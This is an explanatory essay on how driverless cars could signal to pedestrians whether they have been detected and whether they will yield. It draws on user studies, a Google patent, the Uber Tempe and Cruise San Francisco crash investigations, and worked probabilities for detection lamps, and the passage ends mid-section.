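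How much a detection message helps someone therefore depends on how the car treats the people it perceives. Suppose that a car at a corner without a marked crossing perceives the waiting pedestrian in 98 encounters out of 100 and yields in 30 of those 98. Before she sees any message, the chance that the car will yield to her is 30%. If a perfectly reliable lamp then shows that the car has perceived her, the chance rises to 30 in 98, or about 31%, so the message barely helps her predict whether the car will yield.

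Suppose that the same car is at a zebra crossing and yields to everyone it perceives. A lit lamp now raises the chance that the car will yield from 98% to 100%, and the lamp stays dark in the two encounters in 100 where the car hasn't perceived her and could have killed her. So a detection message is more useful where a rule already settles who goes first than where the two sides have to work it out. A reliable message that the car is yielding to her would be enough in either place.

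### What people asked for after meeting driverless shuttles

The study that researchers most often cite in favour of detection messages is *What externally presented information do VRUs require* (Merat, Louw and colleagues, 2018). ("VRUs" are vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists.) It reports on a questionnaire completed by 664 people in La Rochelle, Lausanne and Trikala, where the European project CityMobil2 ran small driverless shuttles at about 10 km/h, with a trained operator on board for emergencies. All of the respondents had ridden in a shuttle at least once, and most had encountered the shuttles between one and five times.

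Participants looked at two versions of a photograph of a shuttle among pedestrians, one with a marked lane for the shuttle and one without. For each version, they rated how important it was to receive five pieces of information, on a scale from 1 to 5. These were the average ratings:

| Information about the shuttle | Without lane markings | With lane markings | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether it is turning | 4.00 | 3.80 | 0.20 |
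| Whether it is stopping | 3.99 | 3.88 | 0.11 |
| Whether it has detected me | 3.93 | 3.87 | 0.06 |
| Whether it is going to start moving | 3.88 | 3.84 | 0.04 |
| How fast it is going | 3.64 | 3.60 | 0.04 |

The averages don't support the claim in the paper's abstract, repeated in the later overview of the interACT project by Merat and colleagues, that detection is the most important message. Detection came third without lane markings and second with them, and the top four items were so close that ranking them makes little sense. People favoured detection only in La Rochelle, where they also favoured information about turning. People in Lausanne considered everything except speed important, and people in Trikala had no significant preference.

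A more cautious reading is that people wanted to know whether the shuttle had detected them and what it was about to do. They cared less about its speed, probably because they could see that it was slow. The questionnaire didn't cover status messages or instructions, so its results don't show how people would have rated them.

### What people made of the messages when they saw them

Faas, Mathis and Baumann (2020), in *External HMI for self-driving vehicles*, showed 59 participants the messages instead of asking them to imagine them. The participants encountered a simulated driverless vehicle either at an intersection without signals or in a parking lot. Each experienced five conditions: no display, status alone, status with detection, status with intent, and all three together.

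Participants felt safer, trusted the vehicle more and found it more transparent with any display than with none. Most of this improvement came from the status message, which they said explained why nobody was driving. Adding an intent message further improved their experience of the vehicle and made it seem more intelligent and transparent. Participants also said the intent message gave them an extra sense of safety.

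Adding a detection message to the status message didn't make people feel any better than the status message alone. It also worsened traffic flow, and participants considered it an obvious gimmick. The intent message didn't improve traffic flow either, so the evidence for it in this experiment comes from what participants felt and said.

The status message had a strong effect on how safe people felt, but it didn't tell them whether the vehicle would stop. Feeling safer may be reasonable if they would otherwise have suspected that a car with an empty seat was out of control. But understanding why the seat is empty doesn't help a person decide when to cross. A designer who measured only feelings of safety might provide only the status message and leave out the information people need to make that decision.

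### Why the two studies seem to disagree

The shuttle survey did not rank detection first, so the two studies disagree less than that claim suggested. In both, people valued information about what the vehicle would do next. But people who had met the shuttles rated detection at almost 4 out of 5, while those who saw a detection message in the other study thought it a gimmick, and this difference still needs explaining.

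The questionnaire and the experiment probably differ in large part because wanting a message is different from having to use it. People could easily rate all five items as important on the questionnaire, but on the street every extra message takes time to read. Someone who has just learned that the car has detected her may also wait for a further sign that it will stop, which could be how the detection message held up traffic in the experiment.

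Merat and colleagues asked how important each piece of information was by itself, whereas Faas and colleagues measured what a detection message added for people who already had a status message. If participants assumed that any working driverless vehicle would detect someone in front of it, the detection message gave them little new information. Experiment participants also have good reason to think that the researchers won't let a vehicle hit them, so they may worry less about detection than they would on the street.

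The lack of a driver's acknowledgement would probably also matter more in a shared space, a street where pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles mix with as few signs and rules as possible, than on an ordinary road. People in a shared space are supposed to rely on eye contact and other non-verbal communication, according to *Is Shared Space a safe solution for pedestrians and cyclists?* by SWOV, the Dutch institute for road safety research.

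However, the shuttle survey offers little support for this. When the lane markings were removed from the photograph, people's ratings of the importance of knowing whether the shuttle was turning rose by 0.20 points, and their ratings for knowing whether it was stopping rose by 0.11. The rating for detection rose by only 0.06, which was not statistically significant. So without markings to show where the shuttle would go, people mainly wanted more information about its next move. Faas and colleagues also included a parking lot, where priority is often as unclear as in a shared space, and the benefit of having some display was consistent across both settings.

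Beliefs about priority offer a better explanation. Most people in the shuttle survey thought they had priority over the shuttle when there was no marked lane. If they also expected it to stop for anyone it detected, they would have taken a detection message to mean much the same as a yielding message, as at the zebra crossing above. People at an intersection without signals can't assume that a vehicle will stop for them if it has detected them.

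Even with the shuttles, being detected didn't always help. Merat and colleagues describe standstills during a CityMobil2 demonstration on a busy seafront in Sardinia. The shuttle couldn't steer around a person in its path, so it stopped and waited until the person moved or the operator stepped in. A lamp signalling that the shuttle had detected someone would have been lit throughout. People needed to know that the shuttle couldn't go round them and would continue once they moved aside.

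No direct replication of either study seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. The broadest recent review, *Rethinking External Communication of Autonomous Vehicles* (Tran, Dey and Tomitsch, 2026), examined 620 publications, 89 of which dealt with message content. It reports that earlier reviews often, but not always, find intent messages ranked above detection messages. It did not pool the results statistically because studies used the same labels for different measures and ranged from virtual reality to real roads.

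According to *External Human-Machine Interface based on Intent Recognition* (2025), most external interfaces so far show only that the vehicle intends to stop or yield.

### Adding detection to an intent message

*Communicating Awareness and Intent in Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction* (Mahadevan, Somanath and Sharlin, 2018) found that participants in its experiments wanted a vehicle to communicate both its awareness of the pedestrian and its intent, but leaned towards intent. The researchers first asked ten people with interface design experience to sketch displays that would communicate both. All 34 sketches included intent, but 12 left out awareness.

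The team then built four prototypes and tested them with twenty people. Ten encountered a remote-controlled Segway indoors, and the other ten encountered a car in a parking lot, whose driver claimed to be there only to collect data. One prototype was a light strip that used different colours to show that the vehicle wouldn't stop, had noticed the pedestrian, had stopped or was about to start. Another paired a spoken "I see you" with a red, yellow or green light beside the pedestrian.

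Six of the ten people in the Segway study and seven of the ten in the car study considered intent more important than awareness. One explained that when a driver has seen you, you expect him to slow down, "but you never know". The participants' reasoning is probably more informative than the count, because 13 of 20 is only a modest majority and every prototype combined the two messages, so nobody experienced one without the other.

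Dey and colleagues (2020), in *Distance-based eHMIs for the Interaction between Automated Vehicles and Pedestrians*, tested what happens when a display of the pedestrian's location accompanies an intent message. Their participants watched videos of a car approaching at 50 km/h and moved a slider to show how willing they were to cross. They saw the car with four arrangements:

- no display
- a light bar on the bumper that glowed steadily while the car was driving on and pulsed when it was going to yield
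- the same light bar with a patch of light on the windscreen that followed the pedestrian's position
- the same light bar with a progress bar on the windscreen that filled up as the car came to a stop

The bumper light began to pulse 60 metres from the pedestrian, before the car started braking at 45 metres. The windscreen displays came on at 25 metres, where earlier research had found that pedestrians begin to look towards the driver.

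When the car yielded, the location display worked best. With it, people's willingness to cross fell less as the car approached and recovered sooner. The difference from the light bar alone was significant from 5.5 to 1.5 seconds before the car stopped. The progress bar added little until the last moment, because people found it hard to relate a half-filled windscreen to a place on the road.

The two experiments added detection information to different messages, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the finding that detection messages are a gimmick. Faas and colleagues added it to a status message, so participants learned that the vehicle had perceived them but not what it would do. In the videos, the light bar already showed that the car would yield, and the patch of light showed whom it was yielding to. One participant said that a car can slow down for many reasons, and that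 the location display felt like a personal acknowledgement.

The location display also came on only when the car was yielding. Dey and colleagues summarise its meaning as "I have seen you and I am yielding". The experiment therefore didn't test how people would respond if the patch of light also followed them while the car drove past. They might well take it as permission to cross. A designer who wants the same result would have to reserve the display for yielding, so people the car has perceived but won't yield to would get no acknowledgement.

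Of 25 people, 12 preferred the location display and 13 the progress bar. Some doubted that the car was tracking them, especially on a street with other pedestrians, where they might misread a signal meant for someone else. One didn't care whom the car was stopping for as long as she could tell where it would stop.

The same experiment provides the clearest evidence for an intent message that means "driving on". In some videos, the car slowed from 50 to 20 km/h and drove past the pedestrian. Without a display, people's willingness to cross rose as the car slowed, then dropped abruptly when they realised it wasn't stopping. With the steady light bar, their willingness stayed lower and they no longer mistook the slowing for yielding. The researchers had explained the lights beforehand and everyone saw the videos without a display first, so people meeting such a car for the first time would probably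 do worse.

### Information or instructions

Pedestrians often like being told what to do. One of the Segway participants appreciated hearing "I see you" and "cross" because the words directly acknowledged the vehicle's intent. An instruction such as "walk" is also quick to use, because the pedestrian doesn't have to work out what it means for her, as she would if the car displayed "stopping".

Yet the reviews that Tran and colleagues compared mostly recommend messages about the vehicle's state or intent over instructions to pedestrians. Researchers call such messages allocentric and instructions egocentric, because instructions take the pedestrian's point of view. The reviews argue that allocentric messages are less likely to be misunderstood. An instruction may also suit one pedestrian but endanger another who sees it at the same time, and it can mislead people when the traffic changes.

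A deeper reason is that a car can give reliable information only about itself. *Get Out of The Way!* (Bazilinskyy, Kooijman and colleagues, 2022) includes a scenario in which a truck stops at a crosswalk while a car that the pedestrian can't see comes up beside it at 30 km/h and overtakes. If the truck displayed "cross", it would send her into the car's path. If it displayed "stopping", the message would be true, and she would still have a reason to look round the truck before going further.

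The vehicle also lacks information that the pedestrian has about herself. She may walk slowly, be waiting for a child to catch up, or not want to cross at all. If she knows what the car will do, she can weigh that with what she knows about herself and decide whether to cross. An instruction gives her less control because it makes part of that decision for her and hides the reasons for it.

The distinction is less sharp in practice than the reviews suggest, because many people will take "yielding" as an invitation to cross. In *Peeking Ahead of the Field Study*, a green light strip is an instruction to cross, but another designer could use the same light to mean that the car has stopped. Better wording won't stop people from walking out without looking, but it does make clear what the company is promising, which matters if someone is hurt. Tran and colleagues note that research on external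 interfaces has largely ignored liability.

### Messages in a near-collision

The argument for informing people assumes that they have time to use the information. Bazilinskyy and colleagues studied what happens when they have about a second. Twenty pairs of participants shared a virtual reality simulation, with one person steering a car and the other crossing the road in a motion suit. The researchers timed the signal to start walking so that the pair's paths would conflict, and used buildings or vehicles to hide each person from the other.

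In half of the conflict trials, the front of the car displayed a walking figure with arrows pointing left or right, depending on the car's position in the road. In one scenario, the display came on when the car was roughly 9 metres away, leaving the pedestrian 1.1 seconds at 30 km/h. The researchers chose an instruction because a pedestrian might have to look straight at a text message to read it, and would have to work out how to move from a message about the car's intent. They also cite earlier research in which warnings showing which way to escape worked better under time pressure than warnings showing where the danger was.

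Pedestrians stepped back more with the arrows than without them, and they reported a better understanding of what the car was going to do. Some never noticed the display. Participants were mostly students in their early twenties. They went through the conflicts repeatedly, so they had more reason to expect one than someone crossing an ordinary street.

This is a good case for an instruction, as long as the arrow doesn't send the pedestrian the same way the car swerves. If it does, stepping back makes things worse. In the experiment, a human was steering, so the display couldn't account for where the car would go next. A driverless car could choose its path and the arrow's direction together, and Bazilinskyy and colleagues suggest linking such displays to automatic emergency steering. Until someone tests that combination, braking is safer to rely on.

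### The minimum for each situation

A designer can test any proposed message by asking whether it would change what the person does. If it wouldn't, she doesn't need it. The table applies this test to some common situations and lists the least a person needs to find out in each, whether from the vehicle's movement, a rule she can rely on or a separate signal. Some entries rest on experiments, and others only on the reasoning above.

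| Situation | Minimum information needed | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| She sees a moving car with an empty driver's seat for the first time | The car is driving itself | Experiment by Faas and colleagues |
| A car approaches at a steady speed and won't yield | It is driving on | Its movement usually shows this; the steady light bar helped in the videos by Dey and colleagues |
| A car slows down where priority is unclear | Whether it is yielding or only slowing | Same video experiment |
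| She has priority, as at a zebra crossing | The car will stop for her; if she can rely on it to stop for everyone it perceives, that it has perceived her | Reasoning |
| A car has stopped where she wants to cross | It is waiting for her, with a warning before it moves off | Reasoning; the light strip by Mahadevan and colleagues included such a warning |
| A slow shuttle approaches in a shared space | Whether it will stop or turn, and whether it has detected her | Ratings collected by Merat and colleagues |
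| A shuttle and a person are blocking each other | The shuttle can't go round her and will continue when she moves | Reports of standstills; untested |
| A car is about to pass a cyclist or a person working at the roadside | It has perceived them and will leave enough room | Reasoning |
| A collision is about a second away | Which way to move, provided that the car's own manoeuvre fits | Simulator experiment by Bazilinskyy and colleagues; untested with automatic steering |

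## Tie the message to what the machine has perceived

An engineer chooses which step in the car's software turns on a detection message, such as a lamp on the roof, and that choice determines what a pedestrian can conclude from it. A lamp that comes on as soon as a sensor picks up an object gives the earliest signal, but the object may be a postbox. The lamp tells the pedestrian more if it comes on only after the car has planned how to respond to her, but by then she may already have had to decide whether to cross.

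### From laser points to a sign

*Pedestrian notifications* (Urmson, Mahon and colleagues, 2015) describes the complete process from sensor input to displayed sign. Google filed this patent in December 2013, and Waymo now owns it. The patent doesn't prove that any car worked this way, but it shows how much has to happen before the sign comes on.

The car's laser scanner measures the distance to points all around it. In a step called detection, software groups points that lie close together and treats each cluster as an object with a position and a size.

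A model then classifies the object by its size, speed, position and similarity to objects the system has already identified. In the patent's example, the model gives an object about 5 feet tall and 14 inches wide a 99% likelihood of being a pedestrian, 0.5% of being a cyclist and 0.5% of being a vehicle. The software can also use the map to classify an object as a pedestrian because it is inside a crosswalk.

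The software tracks the object over time to work out its speed and heading and predict where it will go. It treats someone standing at a crosswalk as intending to walk straight across, and predicts that someone already in the road will keep going in the same direction. It may classify a person further from the kerb as not intending to cross.

If the person's predicted path crosses the car's, the computer checks whether slowing down would give her enough time to cross (the patent suggests 30 seconds) without the car coming within 20 feet of her. If not, it checks whether the car can stop without braking so hard that it skids or frightens people. If the car can do neither, and the law doesn't require it to stop, it carries on.

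The car displays a sign only at this stage, such as a walking figure with the words "safe to cross" or a crossed-out figure. The patent also suggests robotic eyes, so that a pedestrian can recognise that the vehicle "sees" her. But every notification in this scheme follows from the chosen plan, so the eyes would depend on much more than whether the car had detected her. A pedestrian who got no sign couldn't tell whether the lasers had missed her or the software had predicted that she would stay on the pavement.

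An engineer could connect a lamp to any of these steps, with different results:

| Step that switches the lamp on | What a lit lamp would mean | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The sensors have picked up something where she is standing | The software may take her for a road sign or a parked car |
| Classification | The software currently treats the object as a person | It may change its answer in the next frame |
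| Tracking and prediction | The software has followed her for long enough to predict her path | The prediction may be wrong, or the car may plan to go first |
| Planning | The car plans to slow down or stop for her | The plan may change before the car acts on it |
| Action | The car is braking | The lamp may come on too late to help her decide |

"Perceived" fits only from the third row onwards, because a car that recognises someone for a single frame can't do much for her. A message that the car is yielding belongs in the last two rows.

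Whichever step the engineer chooses, the lamp should use the same list of objects the car uses to plan its movements. A separate camera with its own person detector would be cheaper to add to an existing car, but the lamp would then also light up for people the planning software hasn't detected.

### Thresholds, delay and flicker

Classification produces a probability, so someone has to decide how high it must be for the lamp to come on. In the example by Burton and colleagues, where the probability of a pedestrian fell from 83% to 26% between two frames, the lamp would go out if the threshold were 50%. With a threshold of 20%, it would stay on, but it would also light up for many more road signs.

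The car should need less evidence that an object is a person to slow down than to light its lamp. Braking for a road sign jolts the passengers and may surprise the driver behind, but lighting the lamp by mistake may bring someone into the road. With these thresholds, the car will sometimes stop for a person without lighting its lamp, which does that person little harm.

To prevent flicker, an engineer can make the software wait until several frames in a row agree before it lights the lamp. If the software handles ten frames a second and needs five to agree, the lamp comes on half a second late, and a car at 30 miles an hour travels nearly 7 metres in that time. The engineer can also keep the lamp on through short gaps in detection. The lamp then looks steadier from the kerb, but it stays lit during the gaps for a person the car no longer detects.

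It is therefore safer to delay switching the lamp on than to delay switching it off. A lamp that comes on after a delay and goes out at once will still blink sometimes, and people may mistake the blinking for a message. In the videos by Dey and colleagues, a pulsing light bar meant that the car would yield.

The lamp should also go dark when anything breaks. For example, the software could resend the "on" command several times a second, and the lamp could turn off if the commands stop. That would prevent a frozen computer from leaving the lamp lit and falsely reassuring people.

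### What a lit lamp and a dark lamp are worth

Some invented figures show what a pedestrian can learn from such a lamp. Suppose that by the time she has to decide, the car has detected her in 99% of encounters. The lamp lights up in 98% of those. It also lights up in 5% of the encounters in which the car has missed her, because it was meant for someone nearby. In 10,000 encounters, this gives:

| | Lamp lit | Lamp dark | Total |
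|---|---|---|---|
| The car has detected her | 9,702 | 198 | 9,900 |
| The car has not detected her | 5 | 95 | 100 |
| Total | 9,707 | 293 | 10,000 |

Before she looks at the lamp, the chance that the car has detected her is 99%. If the lamp is lit, that chance rises to 9,702 in 9,707, or about 99.95%, which confirms what she already had good reason to expect. If the lamp is dark, the chance that the car has missed her rises from 1% to 95 in 293, or about 32%, so she should not walk.

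Working in odds explains this result. A lit lamp multiplies the odds of detection by 0.98/0.05, or about 20, but those odds were already 99:1. A dark lamp multiplies the odds of a miss by 0.95/0.02, or about 48, which raises them from 1:99 to about 1:2.

A warning light for people the car has missed would not solve this problem, because the car would have to perceive them to switch it on. They can learn that it has missed them only from the absence of a signal.

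But people can learn something from the absence of a light only if they expect a lamp. Someone who has never heard of detection lamps just sees an ordinary car with no light on its roof, and even someone who has heard of them may not know which cars have one. If half of the cars in the example have no lamp and she can't tell them apart, she sees no light in about 5,150 of 10,000 encounters, and the car has failed to detect her in about 97 of those. Seeing no light then raises the chance that the car has missed her only from 1% to 1.9%. To know when to expect a lamp, she would need a visible mark on every car that has one, or a rule that every driverless car must have a lamp. She must also be standing where she could see the lamp if it were on, and in strong sunlight she may mistake a lit lamp for a dark one.

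A cautious threshold also makes her wait unnecessarily. In two out of three encounters with a dark lamp, the car had detected her. This happens in only two of every hundred encounters, so she can tolerate it. But suppose the engineer raises the threshold to prevent false lights, and the lamp now fails to come on for 20% of the people the car has detected. She then sees a dark lamp in 2,075 encounters out of 10,000, and the chance that the car has missed her when the lamp is dark is less than 5%. Most people would have some reason to ignore a lamp like that, and would do so.

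### A sign that appears only when intentions conflict

Some recent designs keep the sign off unless it is needed. *External Human-Machine Interface based on Intent Recognition* proposes a sign that lights up only when the car and the pedestrian seem to have conflicting plans about who goes first, to avoid distracting people who are managing well without it.

The software starts from the acceleration that the pedestrian would need to reach the crossing point at the same moment as the car:

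a = 2(d − vT) / T²

Here d is her distance from the point where their paths cross, v is her speed, and T is the time until the car gets there. Suppose the car is two seconds away. If she is 3 metres from the point and walking at 1 metre a second, she would have to speed up by 0.5 metres a second every second to reach it at the same time as the car, so she will probably let the car pass. If she is 1 metre away, she would have to slow down by the same amount, so she will probably cross first. The software does the corresponding calculation for the car.

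The researchers trained a classifier on 275 encounters that drones had filmed at German intersections, so that it could work out from these quantities who would go first. For each side, the software then produces a number between 0 and 1 that is higher when that side is more inclined to go. It combines the two numbers, s and p, into a cooperation score:

score = s(1 − p) + p(1 − s)

The score is close to 1 when one side is clearly going and the other is clearly waiting. The software recalculates it in every frame. The sign comes on if the score is below 0.9 and both sides seem about to go or both seem about to wait.

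That threshold doesn't rule out any conflicts, because the score can never exceed 0.5 when both numbers are above 0.5 or both are below it. Scores between 0.5 and 0.9 arise only when the two sides weakly agree, and the published rules don't cover that case. These encounters can switch into conflict and back from one frame to the next, so a car using the method on the street would need some protection against flicker.

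In a virtual reality test with 32 people, participants started crossing sooner with the intent-based sign when the car yielded. They took an average of 4.8 seconds from first looking at the car to starting to cross, compared with 5.4 seconds with a "WALK" sign that always came on at 25 metres and 6.9 seconds with no sign. They also reported paying more attention to the rest of the traffic with the intent-based sign than with the 25-metre sign.

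When the car drove on, the intent-based sign came on in 17 of the 32 trials. In the other 15, the software judged that the pedestrian was already waiting and left the sign dark. This made sense in the simulator, where the software didn't have to find the pedestrian with cameras or lasers. On the street, a dark sign would mean either that the car has judged that the pedestrian is already waiting or that it has failed to detect her. If the car misses 1% of people and leaves the sign dark for 15 of every 32 it detects, a dark sign raises the chance that she has been missed from 1% to only about 2%.

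The design reduces distraction, but people can't learn anything from an unlit lamp. That may be a good tradeoff for an intent message, which is meant to settle who goes first, but it means the same sign can't be used as a detection message.

### Tempe, March 2018

Two crashes show how one step can fail to lead to the next. The first happened at about ten at night in Tempe, Arizona, when an Uber test car hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk. The car was driving itself, with an employee behind the wheel to supervise it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed how the software had interpreted the sensor data on her.

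The next table lists its main findings. The car had no detection lamp, so the last two columns show what two imaginary lamps would have done.

| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | Where it expected her to go | Lamp tied to detection | Lamp tied to "pedestrian or cyclist" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not into the car's path | On | Off |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere | On | Off |
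| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle, then vehicle and unknown object by turns | Nowhere, or along the next lane | On | Off |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere, then along the next lane | On | On |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's way | On | Off |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Along the car's own lane | On | On |

A lamp tied to the class "pedestrian" alone would have stayed dark, because the software never put her in that class. The NTSB attributed this to a design that made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk, as she was. The Google patent does allow for them, but it too uses an object's location on the map as evidence that it is a person. Any software that uses this evidence will classify people with less confidence away from marked crossings, where they most need to know whether it has recognised them.

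The changes of class also made the software worse at predicting the woman's path. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains that the software predicted an object's path partly from its earlier positions, but ignored those positions whenever the object's class changed. Each time the software reclassified the woman, who was walking steadily across the road, it treated her as a new object and predicted that she would stay where she was.

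The software predicted a collision only 1.2 seconds before impact, and Uber had designed it to wait one second before braking. Uber worried about false alarms and relied on the employee to step in, but she had spent most of the last six seconds looking down. Uber later changed the software so that it keeps an object's history when it reclassifies the object.

The lamp tied to detection would have done the most harm. It would have shone continuously for 5.6 seconds while the car travelled about 110 metres with no plan to slow down for her. The other lamp would have blinked on and off in the last three seconds.

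A lamp probably would not have saved her. Video shows her looking towards the car about one second before impact, too late for a message to help. Before that, the car kept coming at 44 miles an hour, which was a sign that it wasn't going to yield. An unlit lamp could have added to that warning only if she had looked earlier and had known to expect a lamp.

### San Francisco, October 2023

In the second crash, the software had correctly recognised the pedestrian at first. On 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing a San Francisco street at night against a "Do Not Walk" signal when a human driver in a Nissan hit her and threw her in front of a driverless car owned by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car ran her over, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over.

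Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) builds a timeline from Exponent's report and a second report by Cruise's lawyers. The car began to track the woman 38 seconds before it hit her. According to Cruise, the car detected, classified and tracked her accurately until the Nissan hit her.

So a detection lamp would have been correctly lit as she crossed the car's lane. During the 2.6 seconds she spent in that lane, the car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 miles an hour because the software predicted that she would be out of the way before it arrived, and she was, by a few seconds. She might well have taken a lit lamp to mean that the car was yielding to her. NHTSA, the US regulator for vehicle safety, had also found two public reports of Cruise cars encroaching on pedestrians in crosswalks.

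She then stopped in the next lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The software predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it never accounted for that possibility. The Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did. Within a second, the Cruise car lost track of her. It recognised her on and off after that, and last classified her correctly as a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before impact. A lamp tied to classification would have flickered, and she was in no position to look at it.

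The car did brake at the end, which supports separate thresholds for brakes and lamps. It was no longer tracking a pedestrian in its lane, but it had detected something in the road ahead and was designed to allow for the possibility that this might be a person. It braked too late to avoid hitting her. Cruise wrote that the car "unavoidably" struck her, but Exponent calculated that braking as soon as she entered the lane, 0.78 seconds before impact, would have prevented any contact.

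The software then wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. Its standard response to a side impact was to pull over out of traffic, so the car set off again about a twentieth of a second after it had stopped. Her feet and lower legs were visible to the camera on the car's left side, and the system briefly detected them but didn't classify or track them. The car stopped for good only because its wheels weren't moving as expected.

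A detection message could not have helped her at this stage. She was under the car, and an unlit lamp on its roof would have warned only bystanders, who could already see that she was there. They needed a way to keep the car from moving. Cruise's remote assistants in Arizona could see the car's video within about five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already pulling over. Koopman argues that the car should not have moved again without the assistants' permission, since its recent data showed that it had probably hit someone and then lost track of her. Keeping the car still until a human has checked helps a person in that position more than any signal could.

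In 2023, Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless units. According to its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the fault could occur after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground. Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, between 3 and 27 such collisions could be expected if a fleet with this fault drove 271 million miles, as Waymo's driverless cars have.

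### People whom the software detects less reliably

The woman in Tempe was hard to classify because of where she was and what she was pushing, and the woman in San Francisco because she was on the ground. Some people are harder to detect on every street because of their personal characteristics.

Wilson and colleagues (2019) found that vision software of the kind used in automated vehicles performed worse on pedestrians with darker skin (types 4 to 6 on the six-type Fitzpatrick scale used by dermatologists). Neither the time of day nor pedestrians being partly hidden explained the gap. Age seems to matter too. In *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2025), Li, Chen and colleagues tested eight pedestrian detectors and found that the detectors missed children considerably more often than adults.

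Both studies tested software on camera images. A robotaxi also has radar and lidar, which don't depend on skin colour, so the gaps on the street may be smaller. Lidar also works in the dark. In Tempe, it detected the woman 5.2 seconds before impact, whereas the forward cameras' recordings show her only for the last two seconds. But the early detection didn't help her, because the software kept changing its classification of her.

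A person's shape can also affect how the software classifies them. In the Google patent, the object rated 99% likely to be a pedestrian is 5 feet tall and 14 inches wide. A small child is much shorter, and a person in a wheelchair is both lower and wider. Software trained mainly on standing adults will probably give both a lower probability of being a pedestrian, even when the sensors have measured them accurately.

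Such gaps change the meaning of the lamp for the people concerned, although it looks the same to everyone. Suppose that the car in the invented example detects a child in only 95% of encounters instead of 99%, and that the lamp otherwise works as before:

| | Person detected in 99% of encounters | Person detected in 95% of encounters |
|---|---|---|
| How often a lit lamp is wrong | 1 time in about 1,900 | 1 time in about 370 |
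| Chance that a dark lamp means a miss | 32% | 71% |
| How often the person sees a dark lamp | 2.9% of encounters | 6.7% of encounters |

A lit lamp is less reliable for the child than for an adult, and the child has no way of finding this out. The child also has to wait more than twice as often as an adult. If the software assigns lower confidence to children even when it detects them, so that the lamp lights for only 90% of detected children, children will see a dark lamp in one encounter out of seven.

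Even so, the lamp would help this child more often than an adult. In 10,000 encounters, the car fails to detect the child 500 times, and the lamp stays dark in 475 of those. An adult would get that warning only 95 times in 10,000, because the car detects adults more reliably. The warning helps only if the child knows what a dark lamp means and is patient enough to wait, which is a lot to expect of a six-year-old.

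To even out the waiting, a company has to improve the sensors and the examples from which the software learns. Lowering the lamp's threshold would light the lamp for more children without helping the car detect any more of them, and more of those lit lamps would be wrong.

Anyone who has to judge such a lamp should ask the company for three figures: how often the car has detected people by the time they must decide, how often the lamp lights up for those it has detected, and how often it lights up for those it has missed. The company should report each figure separately for children, wheelchair users, people with darker skin, people away from crosswalks and people at night. The company can't get the first and third figures from the car's own log, because people the software missed don't appear there. Somebody has to mark every person in independent recordings of the same streets.

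## Choose between the vehicle's movement and a separate signal

A detection lamp needs careful checking because it can light up on a car that isn't going to stop. Braking is less likely to give false reassurance, because a car that has slowed to half its speed needs only a quarter of the distance to stop. The person in front of it is already safer, even if its software then changes the plan.

Braking also needs no extra equipment, and people already know what it means. But it gives no notice before the car starts to slow, and once the car is crawling or has stopped, its movement reveals little about what it will do next. A separate signal could fill those gaps if people notice it, understand it and have good reason to believe it.

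### When braking starts

A car's braking distance is its speed squared divided by twice its deceleration. At 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), a car needs about 32 metres to stop if it brakes smoothly, at 3 m/s², and about 16 metres if it brakes abruptly, at 6 m/s².

Suppose a woman at the kerb first looks at the car when it is 40 metres away, and the car will stop level with her.

| | Braking at 3 m/s² | Braking at 6 m/s² |
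|---|---|---|
| Distance from her when braking starts | 32 m | 16 m |
| Time from her first look until braking starts | 0.6 s | 1.7 s |
| Time from her first look until the car has stopped | 5.2 s | 4.0 s |

Smooth braking gives the pedestrian the first evidence about a second earlier, but she waits about a second longer for the car to stop. That delay matters to people who won't walk until a car has stopped.

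Stopping short helps with both. If the car brakes smoothly and stops 5 metres before her, it has to start braking at 37 metres, only 0.2 seconds after she first looks. It also stops 0.4 seconds sooner than if it had stopped level with her, and she has more room if something goes wrong.

How much a pedestrian can infer from a car that isn't braking depends on how cars usually brake. If they all braked at 3 m/s², she would know that a car still at full speed 30 metres away wasn't stopping for her, and she would have two seconds before it reached her. If some brake at 6 m/s², she can't rule out that it will stop until it is 16 metres away, which leaves her 1.2 seconds. A company therefore makes both braking and its absence easier to interpret if all its cars brake early and in the same way.

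### How well people see a car slow down

The times in the table are the earliest at which she could learn anything, because people don't see deceleration at once. Brake lights face backwards, so a pedestrian ahead of the car has to judge from how fast its image grows. Half a second into smooth braking, the car is 0.4 metres further away than it would have been at a steady speed, and it looks about 1.5% smaller. After a full second, it is 1.5 metres further away and looks about 8% smaller, and its image is growing a third more slowly. She can't compare it with a car that kept its speed, so she may well need that full second to be sure.

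Abrupt braking produces the same 8% difference in half a second, because the car is closer and losing speed faster. The head start that smooth braking gives her therefore shrinks from just over a second to about two thirds of a second.

This geometry doesn't show how large a difference people need. Varga, Brand and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Decision-Making for Socially-Compliant Autonomous Driving*, cite research by Tian and colleagues (2023) in which pedestrians relied on the details of a car's deceleration as well as on the time left before it arrived. They also note that people systematically overestimate how much time they have when a car is coming faster, and accept smaller gaps. Early braking at higher speeds therefore helps the people who are most likely to misjudge the car.

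### Movements that people take as a reaction to them

A car slows for many reasons, so a pedestrian also has to decide whether it is slowing because of her. In *Hacking Nonverbal Communication Between Pedestrians and Vehicles in Virtual Reality*, Schmidt, Terwilliger and colleagues had 22 people cross a virtual street in front of a car that moved in 15 different ways. After each attempt, participants said whether the car had reacted to them and whether its behaviour had surprised them.

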